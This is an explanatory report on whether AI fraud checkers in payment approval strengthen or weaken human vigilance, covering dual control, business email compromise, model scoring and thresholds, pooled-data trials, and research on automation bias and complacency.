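# AI checkers in payment approval: do they strengthen or weaken human fraud vigilance?

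## How payments are approved and where an AI checker fits

Payment approval is the set of checks an organisation makes before money leaves its bank account. Many organisations require two people to approve a payment. This is the two-person rule, which banks and auditors call dual control, maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. Some organisations now add an AI checker, which is software that uses a learned model (sometimes a language model) to score, flag, block or approve payment requests. An AI checker can stop fraud that people miss. It may also change how carefully people check, which is much harder to see from the accounts.

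### One invoice, from receipt to release

Suppose a road salt company sends a city an invoice for $40,000. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, enters the invoice number, date and amount. The clerk does not normally enter the supplier's bank details, because the system copies them from the vendor master file, a list of approved suppliers and their details. Anyone who can change that file can therefore divert all later payments meant for the supplier. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021) advises local governments to limit who may add suppliers, keep that job separate from invoice processing, and control changes to suppliers' banking information.

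The three-way match comes next. The clerk or the software compares the invoice with the purchase order (what the city ordered, and at what price) and with the receiving record (what arrived). At the University of Texas at El Paso, an invoice that fails the match goes into an exceptions folder, and processing stops until someone resolves the difference, according to the university's *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. For contracted services with a recurring monthly charge, the university requires only one receipt at the start of the fiscal year, and after that only two documents have to agree. The match is a good test of whether the quantity and price are right, but it does not check whose bank account the money is going to.

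The invoice then goes to an approver, who must consent before it is paid. This is typically the manager whose budget will pay for the salt, who can say whether the city wanted it. A second approver, often someone more senior or in the finance department, also reviews and approves the request. The Washington State Auditor's Office recommends keeping a list of approvers with a dollar limit for each, and not circulating it widely, because an approval is easier to forge if the forger knows whose is needed. Finally, another employee runs the batch of payments. A supervisor compares the report of scheduled payments with the report of payments made, in case somebody altered a payment in between, and the bank moves the money.

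### What the second approver is for

US federal agencies follow the Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Managers divide the authorising, recording and reviewing of a transaction among different people so that no one person controls all of it, which is meant to reduce error, misuse and fraud. Management may also require approval from several levels or units for riskier transactions.

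Requiring a second approval works well against a dishonest insider. A finance officer who invents a supplier and approves its invoices still has to fool or recruit a colleague to approve them too. GAO acknowledges that no division of duties can rule out two employees acting together. The rule also helps catch mistakes. If the clerk types $400,000 instead of $40,000 and the first approver is in a hurry, the second may notice.

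In both cases the second approver brings something the first lacked, either honesty or a fresh pair of eyes. When an outsider is behind the fraud, both approvers are honest and see the same convincing request, so a forged invoice that fools the first may well fool the second. The second approval adds protection only if the second person is more suspicious or finds out something that is not on the screen. The Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* nevertheless recommends a second review against outsiders as well as insiders. That may be right, but it depends on second approvers doing some checking of their own, and whether they do is an empirical question.

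### Business email compromise

The outsider's standard method is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses by email as an executive, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Often the criminal has broken into a real mailbox, as the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes. An earlier FBI notice, *Business E-mail Compromise*, distinguished two classic forms. In "CEO fraud", a message from an executive's account tells an employee to wire money. In the "supplier swindle", the message appears to come from a company the victim already pays.

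The supplier version usually relies on a request to change bank details. The criminal gets into the salt company's mailbox, reads the correspondence and waits until an invoice is due. Then the city receives an email from the correct address, perhaps in an existing thread, saying the company has changed banks. A clerk enters the new account in the master file. The rest of the payment is genuine, because the city did order and receive the salt at the agreed price. The three-way match therefore passes, and both approvers see a familiar supplier asking for the expected amount.

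Something similar happened to a respondent in the annual payments fraud survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026), a US body for corporate treasury staff. A scammer took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". The scammer also asked for a change of bank account, and staff entered the change before the treasury department could confirm it.

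The usual remedy is a callback, in which someone phones the supplier on a number already on file before changing the details. In the same AFP survey, 94% of organisations said they verify transfer requests this way, and 63% rated the practice very effective. The same share require senior managers to sign off transactions above a threshold, but only 52% rated that very effective. These ratings are opinions, not measurements, but one would expect callbacks to rate higher than sign-offs if the problem is that approvers all see the same forgery.

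Staff do not always make the callbacks their policy requires. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) collects respondents' stories, including several about teams that skipped the callback or asked for confirmation by email, sometimes in the same thread as the false request. One organisation made three payments totalling $150,000 to a supposed supplier and recovered $915. Another respondent told AFP that accounts payable did phone to confirm new details, but used the number in the fraudster's email. That company avoided a loss only by luck. Its system failed to update the account, and when it later sent a wire to the fraudster, the money came back because the receiving account could not accept wires.

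AFP ran the survey in January 2026 and received 465 responses from treasury practitioners. Truist, a US bank, underwrote it, but AFP takes sole responsibility for the questions and conclusions. Of the US organisations surveyed, 76% had experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025, and 74% had experienced business email compromise, up from 63% in 2024, according to Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026). Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the main US network for batch payments between banks. AFP sent its questionnaire to members and prospective members, so this is not a random sample of American employers, and "attempted" fraud includes a fake email that nobody acted on. The 74% may also not be a share of all respondents. One of AFP's charts gives it as a share of organisations that had experienced payments fraud, which would make it about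 56% of all respondents.

Among organisations that had experienced fraud, 70% named fraudulent email as a source and 3% named a malicious insider. Insiders can hide their actions more easily, so 3% is probably too low. Still, the two-person rule developed largely to guard against insiders, while most of the attacks that treasury staff now report come from outside. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Some of the victims were individuals, such as home buyers, rather than organisations.

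### How a model scores a payment

An AI checker starts by turning the payment into numbers, which engineers call features. For the salt invoice these might include the amount, the supplier's average invoice over the past two years, the number of days since anyone changed the supplier's bank details, and whether the city has ever paid this account before. An anomaly model compares these with past payments and measures how unusual they are. GAO mentions analytics of this general kind, which pick out amounts or types of goods outside the expected range. For a single feature the sum is easy. If the supplier's invoices average $40,000 with a standard deviation (a measure of their usual spread) of $5,000, then an invoice for $62,000 lies

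(62,000 − 40,000) / 5,000 = 4.4

standard deviations above the average, which is well outside the supplier's normal pattern. A working model does this for many features together and takes account of how they combine. An account that the city has never paid before is normal for a new supplier and odd for one it has paid for nine years. The result is a single score, say from 0 to 100. Other models train on past payments that people have labelled fraudulent or legitimate, and estimate a probability of fraud. A language model can also read the email and the invoice.

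In the changed-bank-details fraud, the amount may be ordinary, so a model that looked only at amounts would give the payment a low score. The new account is unusual, but a supplier that has changed banks will also have a new account. A high anomaly score means that a payment is unusual, and many unusual payments are legitimate.

The organisation chooses a threshold, and the software flags every payment that scores above it. In an invented example, an organisation handles 10,000 payments a month, of which 10 are fraudulent. With the threshold at 80, the software flags 60 payments, and 7 of them are fraudulent. The catch rate, the share of fraudulent requests stopped, is 70%, assuming that nobody releases a flagged fraud. The other 53 flags are false alarms, meaning flags on legitimate payments. If the organisation lowers the threshold to 50, the software might flag 400 payments, including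 9 of the frauds. The catch rate then rises to 90%, but the number of false alarms rises to 391. With a given model, lowering the threshold removes no flags and can add them on both fraudulent and legitimate payments, so missing fewer frauds generally means more false alarms.

False alarms look rare as a share of legitimate payments but common as a share of flags. At the higher threshold, the software wrongly flags about 0.5% of legitimate payments, but 53 of its 60 flags are wrong, so the person reviewing them sees a tool that is mistaken almost nine times in ten. This happens with any rare event, even when the model is good.

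The catch rate is also hard to measure, because outside an invented example nobody knows the total number of frauds (the 10 here). An organisation learns only about the fraud it stopped and the fraud that came to light later, for instance when the real salt company asked why it had not been paid. Fraud that nobody discovers is left out of the total, so a catch rate measured from known cases will tend to be too high.

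### Four placements

An AI checker's effect on the people in the approval workflow depends a good deal on where in that workflow it is used.

An AI checker used as a filter screens requests before the approvers see them. It blocks suspicious requests or sends them to a fraud reviewer, a specialist who examines payments that a model has flagged. The approvers see only the requests that pass, and may never learn which ones the filter removed.

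When the model is used as an adviser, it attaches a score or a flag to the request, and both approvers still decide. GAO has a category for arrangements like this, in which a person's check relies on information from an automated one. Approvers may read the absence of a flag as a sign that the payment is fine. Some designs show the score before the approver has formed a view, and others show it afterward.

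A model can also replace one of the two approvers, which strictly speaking ends the two-person rule. A dishonest employee then no longer has to fool or recruit a colleague, and only needs to get a payment past the model or be on good terms with whoever sets its threshold. Companies may already go further, since the Journal of Accountancy discusses AI agents that manage purchasing and move money.

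The last screen comes after both people have approved, either in the organisation's own system or at its bank. Under Nacha rules that AFP summarises, the banks that originate ACH payments and the largest payers had to have risk-based fraud monitoring from March 2026, and all other payers from June. A check at this point, or sometimes later, can catch a payment that every earlier step let through. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI reports that the bank holding the account had already frozen it because an earlier victim, a home buyer, had complained the month before. That bank asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, and the city's bank recalled the wire. The FBI's account does not mention any model.

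An organisation can use several placements at once, and some may be using one without counting it. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026) reports that only 17% of organisations said they use AI against payments fraud, with a higher share among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, and that a further 38% are considering it. Those not using it cited cost, immature technology and reliance on existing controls or on their banks. If a company relies on its bank and the bank runs its own model, the company has a last screen whether or not it says that it uses AI.

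Organisations that use AI seem fairly pleased with it. In AFP's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), 49% of them reported more efficient fraud reporting and 43% reported identifying threats in real time. But these percentages come from only about 80 organisations (17% of the 465 in the survey), and neither measures the share of fraud caught or how approvers behaved once the software arrived.

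### Two quantities

The workflow's catch rate is the share of fraudulent requests that a person or a model stops. Human vigilance is how well people do their own checks, including whether they open the invoice, question the new account and phone the supplier, and how much fraud they would stop if no model had flagged it. One measure can rise while the other falls. Suppose approvers working alone stop 60 of every 100 fraudulent requests. The organisation then installs a filter that stops 70, and the approvers stop 10 of the 30 that get through. The workflow now catches 80% of fraud instead of 60%, but the approvers catch only a third of the fraud that reaches them, down from 60%.

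Even that drop would not prove that the approvers had become careless, since the frauds that get past a filter may be harder to spot. A fair test of vigilance has to give the same fraudulent requests to people with and without the AI checker. How much the organisation loses this month depends on the workflow's catch rate. Vigilance matters most when the model is out of service, or when a criminal has found a kind of request that it scores as ordinary. Judging whether an AI checker makes payment approval stronger or weaker therefore requires checking both whether the whole workflow stops a larger share of fraud than before and whether its people still check as well as they did without it.

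## The case that AI checkers strengthen payment approval

One argument for AI checkers is that they can use information the two approvers don't have. When the road salt company appears to change banks, the city's approvers know the supplier, the price and the budget, but all they know about the new account is its number. The bank that holds the account, or the payment network that connects the banks, may have records showing, for example, that the account is a week old, has taken in money from four unrelated businesses and has emptied within an hour each time. A model with data on millions of accounts can pick out that pattern, which even a careful approver has no way to see.

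A model also applies the same standard to every request, even one that arrives late on Friday or comes from the chief executive. If software handles the routine payments, people have more time for the few that need a phone call or someone who knows the supplier.

Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) make perhaps the most ambitious version of this case in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*. Jagtiani works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, but the article expresses only its authors' opinions. They argue that AI helps most by detecting uncertainty early, so that a bank can "deliberately slow down risky transactions, expanding the window for human judgment". This claim concerns human vigilance as well as the catch rate, because a delay helps only if someone uses it to check the transaction.

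### Data from many banks

*Project Hertha*, published in June 2025 by the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is the most careful test of the wider view. The hub's London centre and the Bank of England simulated a national payment system with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year. An AI model trained on anonymised bank records generated the payment histories. The team then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of the accounts in the training data were illicit.

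The team compared three arrangements. In the first, each bank's model had detailed data on only that bank's customers. In the second, a model at the payment system covered every bank's payments but had only the time, amount, purpose and coded identities of sender and receiver. In the third, the banks fed the payment system's risk score into their own models. Every model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, so none could find more illicit accounts simply by flagging more. The team trained the models on nine months of data with seven types of scheme, then tested them on the remaining three months, including on three types missing from the training data. The table gives the share of illicit accounts found.

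| | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar schemes | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New schemes | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The wider view therefore helped find five more of every 100 illicit accounts, and eight more when the scheme was new. It helped most with schemes spread across many accounts at several banks, doubling detection accuracy for some of them. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall gain "material, but small". Banks would have done worse relying on the payment system's score alone than using their own monitoring. Results were best when banks' models learned from past investigations when to use the payment system's score.

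The team also tried anomaly models, which are trained without examples of past crime. On the payment system's data, these models found only 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for a model trained on confirmed cases, and more than nine in ten of the anomaly models' flags were false. This matters to a city that buys an anomaly model for its own payments, because it may have confirmed only two or three frauds in its history. But the city's records include information the payment system lacked, such as how long the city has dealt with a supplier.

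Hertha applies only partly to payment approval. The simulation had no business accounts, and its criminals laundered money in ways that experts had thought of. Business email compromise does need an account to receive the stolen money, so a bank could use similar methods to screen the account in a forged invoice. But a new account may have little history to screen when it receives its first stolen payment.

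Swift, the cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks, tested a shared fraud-detection model with 13 financial institutions (Swift, 2025). Its head of AI, Rachel Levi, argues that banks can protect themselves better together than separately. The model trained at each institution in turn, a method called federated learning that lets customer records stay at the bank. The trials used ten million artificial transactions, and the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on a single institution's data.

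Swift's announcement doesn't give the catch rates or the number of false alarms, so "twice as effective" could mean catching 10% of frauds instead of 5%, or 80% instead of 40%. The result also covers known frauds, which were easier to catch in Hertha. Swift was planning a second phase with real transactions when it made the announcement.

In another part of the trials, participants checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time. This part may be more useful for payment approval. In the Oregon case, the city's bank might not have sent the wire if it could have asked whether the receiving account was already frozen. That check requires a way to share information, but not necessarily an advanced model.

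No approver or investigator took part in the Hertha comparisons, where even the baseline is software, and Swift reports no measurements of people. Both projects compare a model that has more data with one that has less. That is a reasonable test, but neither project compares payment teams with and without an AI checker.

### One standard for every request

People find it hard to question the boss. Impostors exploit this in "CEO fraud", and real executives can exploit it too. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, studies fraud by people against the organisations they work for. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $50,000 when an ordinary employee did. Investigators named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases. Software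 that scores the chief executive's request like anyone else's would at least leave a flag for somebody to explain.

Collusion is an even better argument for a model, because it defeats the two-person rule and a dishonest manager can't recruit a model as an accomplice. At least 1,004 of the 2,402 cases in ACFE's study involved two or more perpetrators. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. These figures show where human controls fail, but not that a model would have caught the same frauds. A colluding pair who know the business can make a false invoice look ordinary.

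AI checkers can also act fast enough to stop a quick fraud. Jagtiani and colleagues write that traditional wire fraud took two or three days of emails, whereas a criminal using deepfakes (computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or face) can sometimes get a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. They point to a Mastercard system that scores a payment before the money moves, so that the sending bank can pause or block it. Under this design, the software holds the payment, so the second approver has an hour to phone the executive and doesn't have to rush.

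Consistency also has a drawback, which Jagtiani and colleagues acknowledge in the same article. Models that learn from the same past data tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Their example is Zillow, a US property company that bought houses using several pricing models built on similar assumptions. When the housing market slowed in 2021, the models overestimated prices together. A tired approver may miss one forged invoice and catch the next, but a model with a blind spot has it for every request, including those from fraudsters who have found it. Jagtiani and colleagues recommend using models that differ from one another and bringing in a person when they disagree. That seems sensible, but it means the organisation still needs people who can judge payments well without a clear answer from the software.

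### Time for the difficult cases

Jagtiani and colleagues illustrate the potential time savings with a hypothetical regional bank whose staff review 800 alerts a day at 15 minutes each. About 90% of the alerts are false. An AI assistant groups related alerts, summarises them and recommends whether to close or escalate each case. Staff then review 400 alerts at 9 minutes each, which cuts the daily work from 200 hours to 60, and the bank still catches "essentially all" of the fraud it caught before.

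If a bank could do this, it would have 140 hours a day for phone calls and difficult cases, but the bank is hypothetical and the figures behind it are weak. The article's source for the halving of alerts is a software vendor's blog post about reducing the volume of computer security logs, which is a different job from reviewing payments. The assumption that almost no fraud slips through would be the hardest for a bank to check, because fraud in a wrongly closed alert may never be discovered.

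The time a model saves staff also depends on its threshold for flagging accounts. When the payment system's model in Hertha flagged only the 500 accounts it rated riskiest, 5% of the flags were false. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flags were false, which leaves staff with many innocent customers to investigate.

Some banks now use AI to investigate suspicious activity. In May 2026, FIS, which supplies software to banks, announced an agent for anti-money-laundering investigations, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself (FIS, 2026). It is built on Anthropic's AI model Claude. FIS says investigators spend most of their time collecting records from systems that don't connect. When a case opens, the agent is supposed to gather evidence from across the bank, compare the activity with known patterns of crime and bring the riskiest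 cases to an investigator. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, says that each of the agent's conclusions links back to its source data and that "every decision stays with the investigator".

FIS says the agent will cut investigations from hours to minutes (or from days to minutes, elsewhere in the announcement). BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first users. By October FIS had launched it for all US banks, including those that were not already clients, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026). Crosman (2026) reports in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* that FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its own agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts.

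These savings are believable, because gathering records is tedious work that software does well. An approver who already has the purchase order, the supplier's payment history and the date of the last bank change on the screen could use the time saved to make the callback. It is less clear whether people do use it that way. FIS plans to judge its agent on cost per case, the amount of low-value manual work and the time each review takes. All three would improve if investigators accepted whatever the agent had put together. FIS does not list a measure of crime found or missed, which would help distinguish better use of investigators' time from uncritical acceptance.

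The companies also describe the product in somewhat conflicting ways. FIS's chief executive, Stephanie Ferris, says every bank wants "AI that acts, not just assists", while Anthropic promises that investigators will still make every decision. Both may be true of the current product, but it is harder to see how both will stay true as FIS extends its agents to credit decisions and fraud prevention, which are on its roadmap.

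Corporate treasury staff report more modest benefits. In AFP's survey, 45% of the organisations that use AI against payments fraud said it had improved their detection of deepfakes. Similar shares reported more efficient fraud reporting and real-time identification. Detecting deepfakes is a good task for software, since an approver may be unable to tell that a convincing video call is fake. Still, the 45% amounts to only about 36 organisations, and they were giving their impressions of tools they had bought.

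### Do organisations with monitoring lose less?

ACFE has the largest set of numbers on whether the software saves money. It asked certified fraud examiners around the world to describe the largest internal fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $70,000 and the median duration was 9 months at organisations with proactive data monitoring, compared with $150,000 and 16 months at those without it.

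Having a code of conduct is associated with almost as large a difference in losses as monitoring data is. Organisations with a code lost a median of $100,000, and those without lost $200,000. A document about ethics is unlikely to halve fraud losses by itself. Organisations that have one are probably better run in other ways, and the same is probably true of organisations that monitor their data. All 18 of the controls that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses. Monitoring is also much more common in organisations with at least 100 employees (58%) than in smaller ones (17%), but size can't explain much of the gap in losses, because median losses were fairly similar across sizes.

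AFP's survey shows how misleading this kind of comparison can be. Large companies are more likely than small ones to use AI against fraud, and they are also more likely to lose money to fraud. In 2025, 66% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion had losses, compared with 48% of smaller ones. Large companies make more payments and attract more criminals, so their higher loss rate doesn't show that AI causes fraud.

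Another reason for caution is that automated monitoring was the first to reveal the fraud in only 3% of ACFE's cases, while tips revealed 43%. About half of the organisations had data monitoring, so even if all of that 3% came from them, monitoring was first in only about 6% of their cases. These figures may slightly understate monitoring's role. An auditor may have followed up a pattern in the data and recorded the case as an audit finding, and a payment that software blocked before any loss is unlikely to appear in a survey of each examiner's largest fraud. ACFE's category also covers tools that don't use a learned model, such as a spreadsheet that looks for duplicate invoices.

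National totals have similar problems. Jagtiani and colleagues cite figures from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, on authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. Cases fell by 20% in 2024, and losses fell by 2% to just over £450 million. They link the decline to banks' investment in real-time detection and in interrupting payments. That may well have helped, but a national total can also fall because criminals have moved to another kind of fraud. On these figures, the average loss per case also rose by more than a fifth. The banks may have become better at stopping small frauds than large ones, and an organisation that pays $40,000 invoices would care more about the large ones.

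A count of fraud stopped before payment would be more direct, but a bank often can't be sure that a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Every false alarm that it counts as a success makes the model look better.

### How much of the case holds up

Much of the evidence comes from organisations that have products to sell. Swift offers payment screening, FIS sells the agent, and the figures for the hypothetical bank come from vendors. The BIS, which has no such product, reports one of the smallest gains. That gain is probably the best guide to how much a wider view adds for a bank that already has a good model. A payment team with no model might gain much more, but none of these sources measured that.

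The remaining evidence still makes a decent case. Pooled data helps models find more crime, at least in simulation, and software that gathers records very probably saves time. If approvers keep checking exactly as before, flags on frauds they would have missed can only raise the workflow's catch rate. The case depends on that assumption. These detection figures can't test it, but experiments that show fraud reviewers a model's score can.

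The assumption is safest when the bank screens payments after both people have approved them. The bank has wider data, and approvers who don't know about the screen can't rely on it. But some treasury staff do know about it, since AFP's respondents gave reliance on their banks as one reason for not using AI themselves.

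## The case that AI checkers weaken human vigilance

The case for AI checkers assumes that approvers go on checking as carefully as before. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have doubted such assumptions since the early 1980s, mostly because of what they saw in aircraft and industrial plants. The same doubt applies to payment approval. The city's software puts a green "low risk" mark beside every invoice that it scores as ordinary. An approver may have released 2,000 payments with green marks, all of them fine as far as anyone knows, when the salt company's invoice arrives with a green mark after a forged change of bank details. The approver probably won't phone the supplier.

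### Less attention and less practice

The classic version of the argument comes from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses plants where a control system runs the process and a human operator steps in when it fails. Engineers install the system because they think the operator is unreliable, but still expect the operator to notice when the system goes wrong.

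Bainbridge argued that automation makes the human monitor's job harder. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a very rare event for more than about half an hour, and operators stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Operators also lose skill through lack of practice, yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has happened and more skill than normal is needed. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Bainbridge also wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, since the operator then has no good grounds for overruling it.

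The most successful systems rarely need anyone to step in, so their operators may need the most training. By that reasoning, an organisation that buys a very good AI checker should spend more on training its approvers, though most people probably wouldn't budget that way.

Unlike a control-room operator who watches a dial for hours, an approver has to make a decision on each invoice. Plants tried to keep operators alert with a similar requirement, making them log their instrument readings, but Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Clicking "approve" takes even less thought. Still, the approver's task isn't impossible in Bainbridge's sense, because an approver who can't recompute a model's score by hand can phone the supplier and ask whether it has changed banks.

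Bainbridge's paper argued from earlier studies and experience, without an experiment of its own. Some 30 years later, *The ironies of automation* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

### Where the attention goes

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain how automation can weaken vigilance in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. Attention is limited, so a person with several tasks has to divide it. A task that the software handles well seems to need little attention, so the person gives more to the tasks that only they are doing. As long as the software works, nothing bad happens, which makes it seem safe to check even less. When the software first fails, the person is attending to something else,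 without ever having decided to be careless.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports one of the founding experiments. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a PC flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The software's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had a constant detection rate were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose software had a changing rate.

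When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the software's reliability made no difference. This suggests the danger is greater for a budget manager who approves forty invoices between meetings than for a fraud reviewer who does nothing else all day. It also means an approver can do well in a quiet training exercise but badly in the month-end rush.

The experiment only partly fits Bainbridge's argument. It compared constant with changing reliability, so an aid doesn't have to be excellent for people to monitor it less closely. It may be enough that the aid seems to behave the same way every day, as a green mark does. The sessions were also short, whereas an approver may work with an AI checker for years before it misses a fraud.

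### Missing flags and wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, an approver might not look at a supplier's new bank account because no flag appeared. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from the software without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, an approver might read "account verified" and release the payment, although the supplier's email looks odd. A green mark can cause either error, since some people will treat it as the absence of a warning and others as advice to pay.

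The clearest early numbers are in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments by Linda Skitka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago, in collaboration with Kathleen Mosier. In one, 80 students did a simulated flight task. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. The table gives the average results per person.

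| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score but made students far worse at noticing events it missed. Students using the aid overlooked about 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students working alone. If an AI checker had the same effect on approvers, the workflow could catch more fraud overall even as the approvers became less vigilant.

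However, the overall score is a poor guide to payments because it counts every event equally. A wrongly approved $40,000 invoice costs the city much more than a needless phone call. The scoring also overstates how well the students without an aid did on the six unannounced events, because any response counted as noticing, even pressing the wrong button. But the same rule applied to both groups, so it can't explain the gap between them.

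Students with the aid were no better at the joystick task, and they didn't find the work any easier. Skitka's measures showed no sign that the attention they saved on the gauges went to other work, which counts against the hope that software will free people for the difficult cases. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map also made more errors of both kinds.

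Later experiments looked at what people do just before a commission error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, summarise two studies in which participants ran a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed the system's faults. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants accepted it in one study and 75% in the other. Most who accepted it had not opened all the readings needed to check it.

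Experiments by Manzey and colleagues point to two further causes. Some people see the contradictory information but discount it, while others look at it without taking it in, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". So a log showing that an approver opened an invoice is weak evidence that they read it. The approver's own account may not be much better. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised cockpits on airline-style decisions, and the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

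The wording of the advice may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when it was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong advice did more damage when it included a recommendation. By analogy, labelling a payment "approve" would be riskier than labelling it "low risk". In their own experiment with 56 engineering students, however, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed the fault or also carried out the repair.

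### Experts, training and a second pair of eyes

These participants were mostly students, but experienced finance directors may be susceptible too. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They also found automation bias in teams.

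Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies at once on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told that they had to, and some were told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

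Neither the prompt nor the order to verify made a significant difference. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 with the ordinary training to 2.59. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion therefore holds for preventing automation bias but is too pessimistic about reducing it. The same teaching had no effect on omission errors. That is a problem for payment approval, where the fraud most likely to reach an approver without a warning is fraud the model scored as ordinary.

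Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. Social loafing, the tendency to work less hard on a shared task, might be part of the reason. The set-up was also closer to a busy colleague glancing over someone's shoulder than to a good two-person rule with separate approvals. One student did all the steering and button-pressing, while the other was supposed to help watch the screen but also had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

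Experiencing a failure seems to work better than instructions. In the life-support studies, people who had already seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were more likely to check its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure affected people's behaviour more than a run of good performance did. Approvers seldom see the checker fail on the job, because a missed fraud may come to light months later or never, and until then the green mark looks correct.

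Another common remedy is to make people answerable for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. A line in the payment policy stating that approvers remain fully responsible could easily have no effect.

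### Evidence from newer AI tools

The software in the early experiments was simple, and an AI checker that reads emails and explains its score might affect people differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, reports that automation bias persists with new AI tools. Its examples include medical diagnosis, and it notes that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025.

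In one randomised experiment in the review, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The first result should worry anyone who relies on callbacks, because accepting the checker's approval takes one click, while questioning it means finding the supplier's old phone number, waiting for an answer and perhaps explaining to a manager why the payment is late. The second result matters because vendors try to create a good opinion of their software when they demonstrate it.

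The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. So neither the 41% from Skitka's flight task nor the 75% from a life-support simulation can serve as a forecast for accounts payable. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The review also notes a shortage of long-term studies, so it is unclear whether approvers would settle into a stable level of checking or keep checking less over time.

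### When checking less makes sense

A good objection to this case is that checking less may be the right response to reliable software. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that people accused of "complacency" are often behaving reasonably. The software they had studied, which marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others. The harmful effects could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted it.

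Alberdi and colleagues describe two ways sensible people come to miss more of what the software misses. People learn from experience that unmarked areas rarely contain cancer, so they search those areas less. They may also demand stronger evidence before acting on an unmarked area, because the software already flags extra cases and a clinic can recall only so many patients. Similarly, an approver with time for five callbacks a day could stop phoning about slightly odd invoices once the software flags five others.

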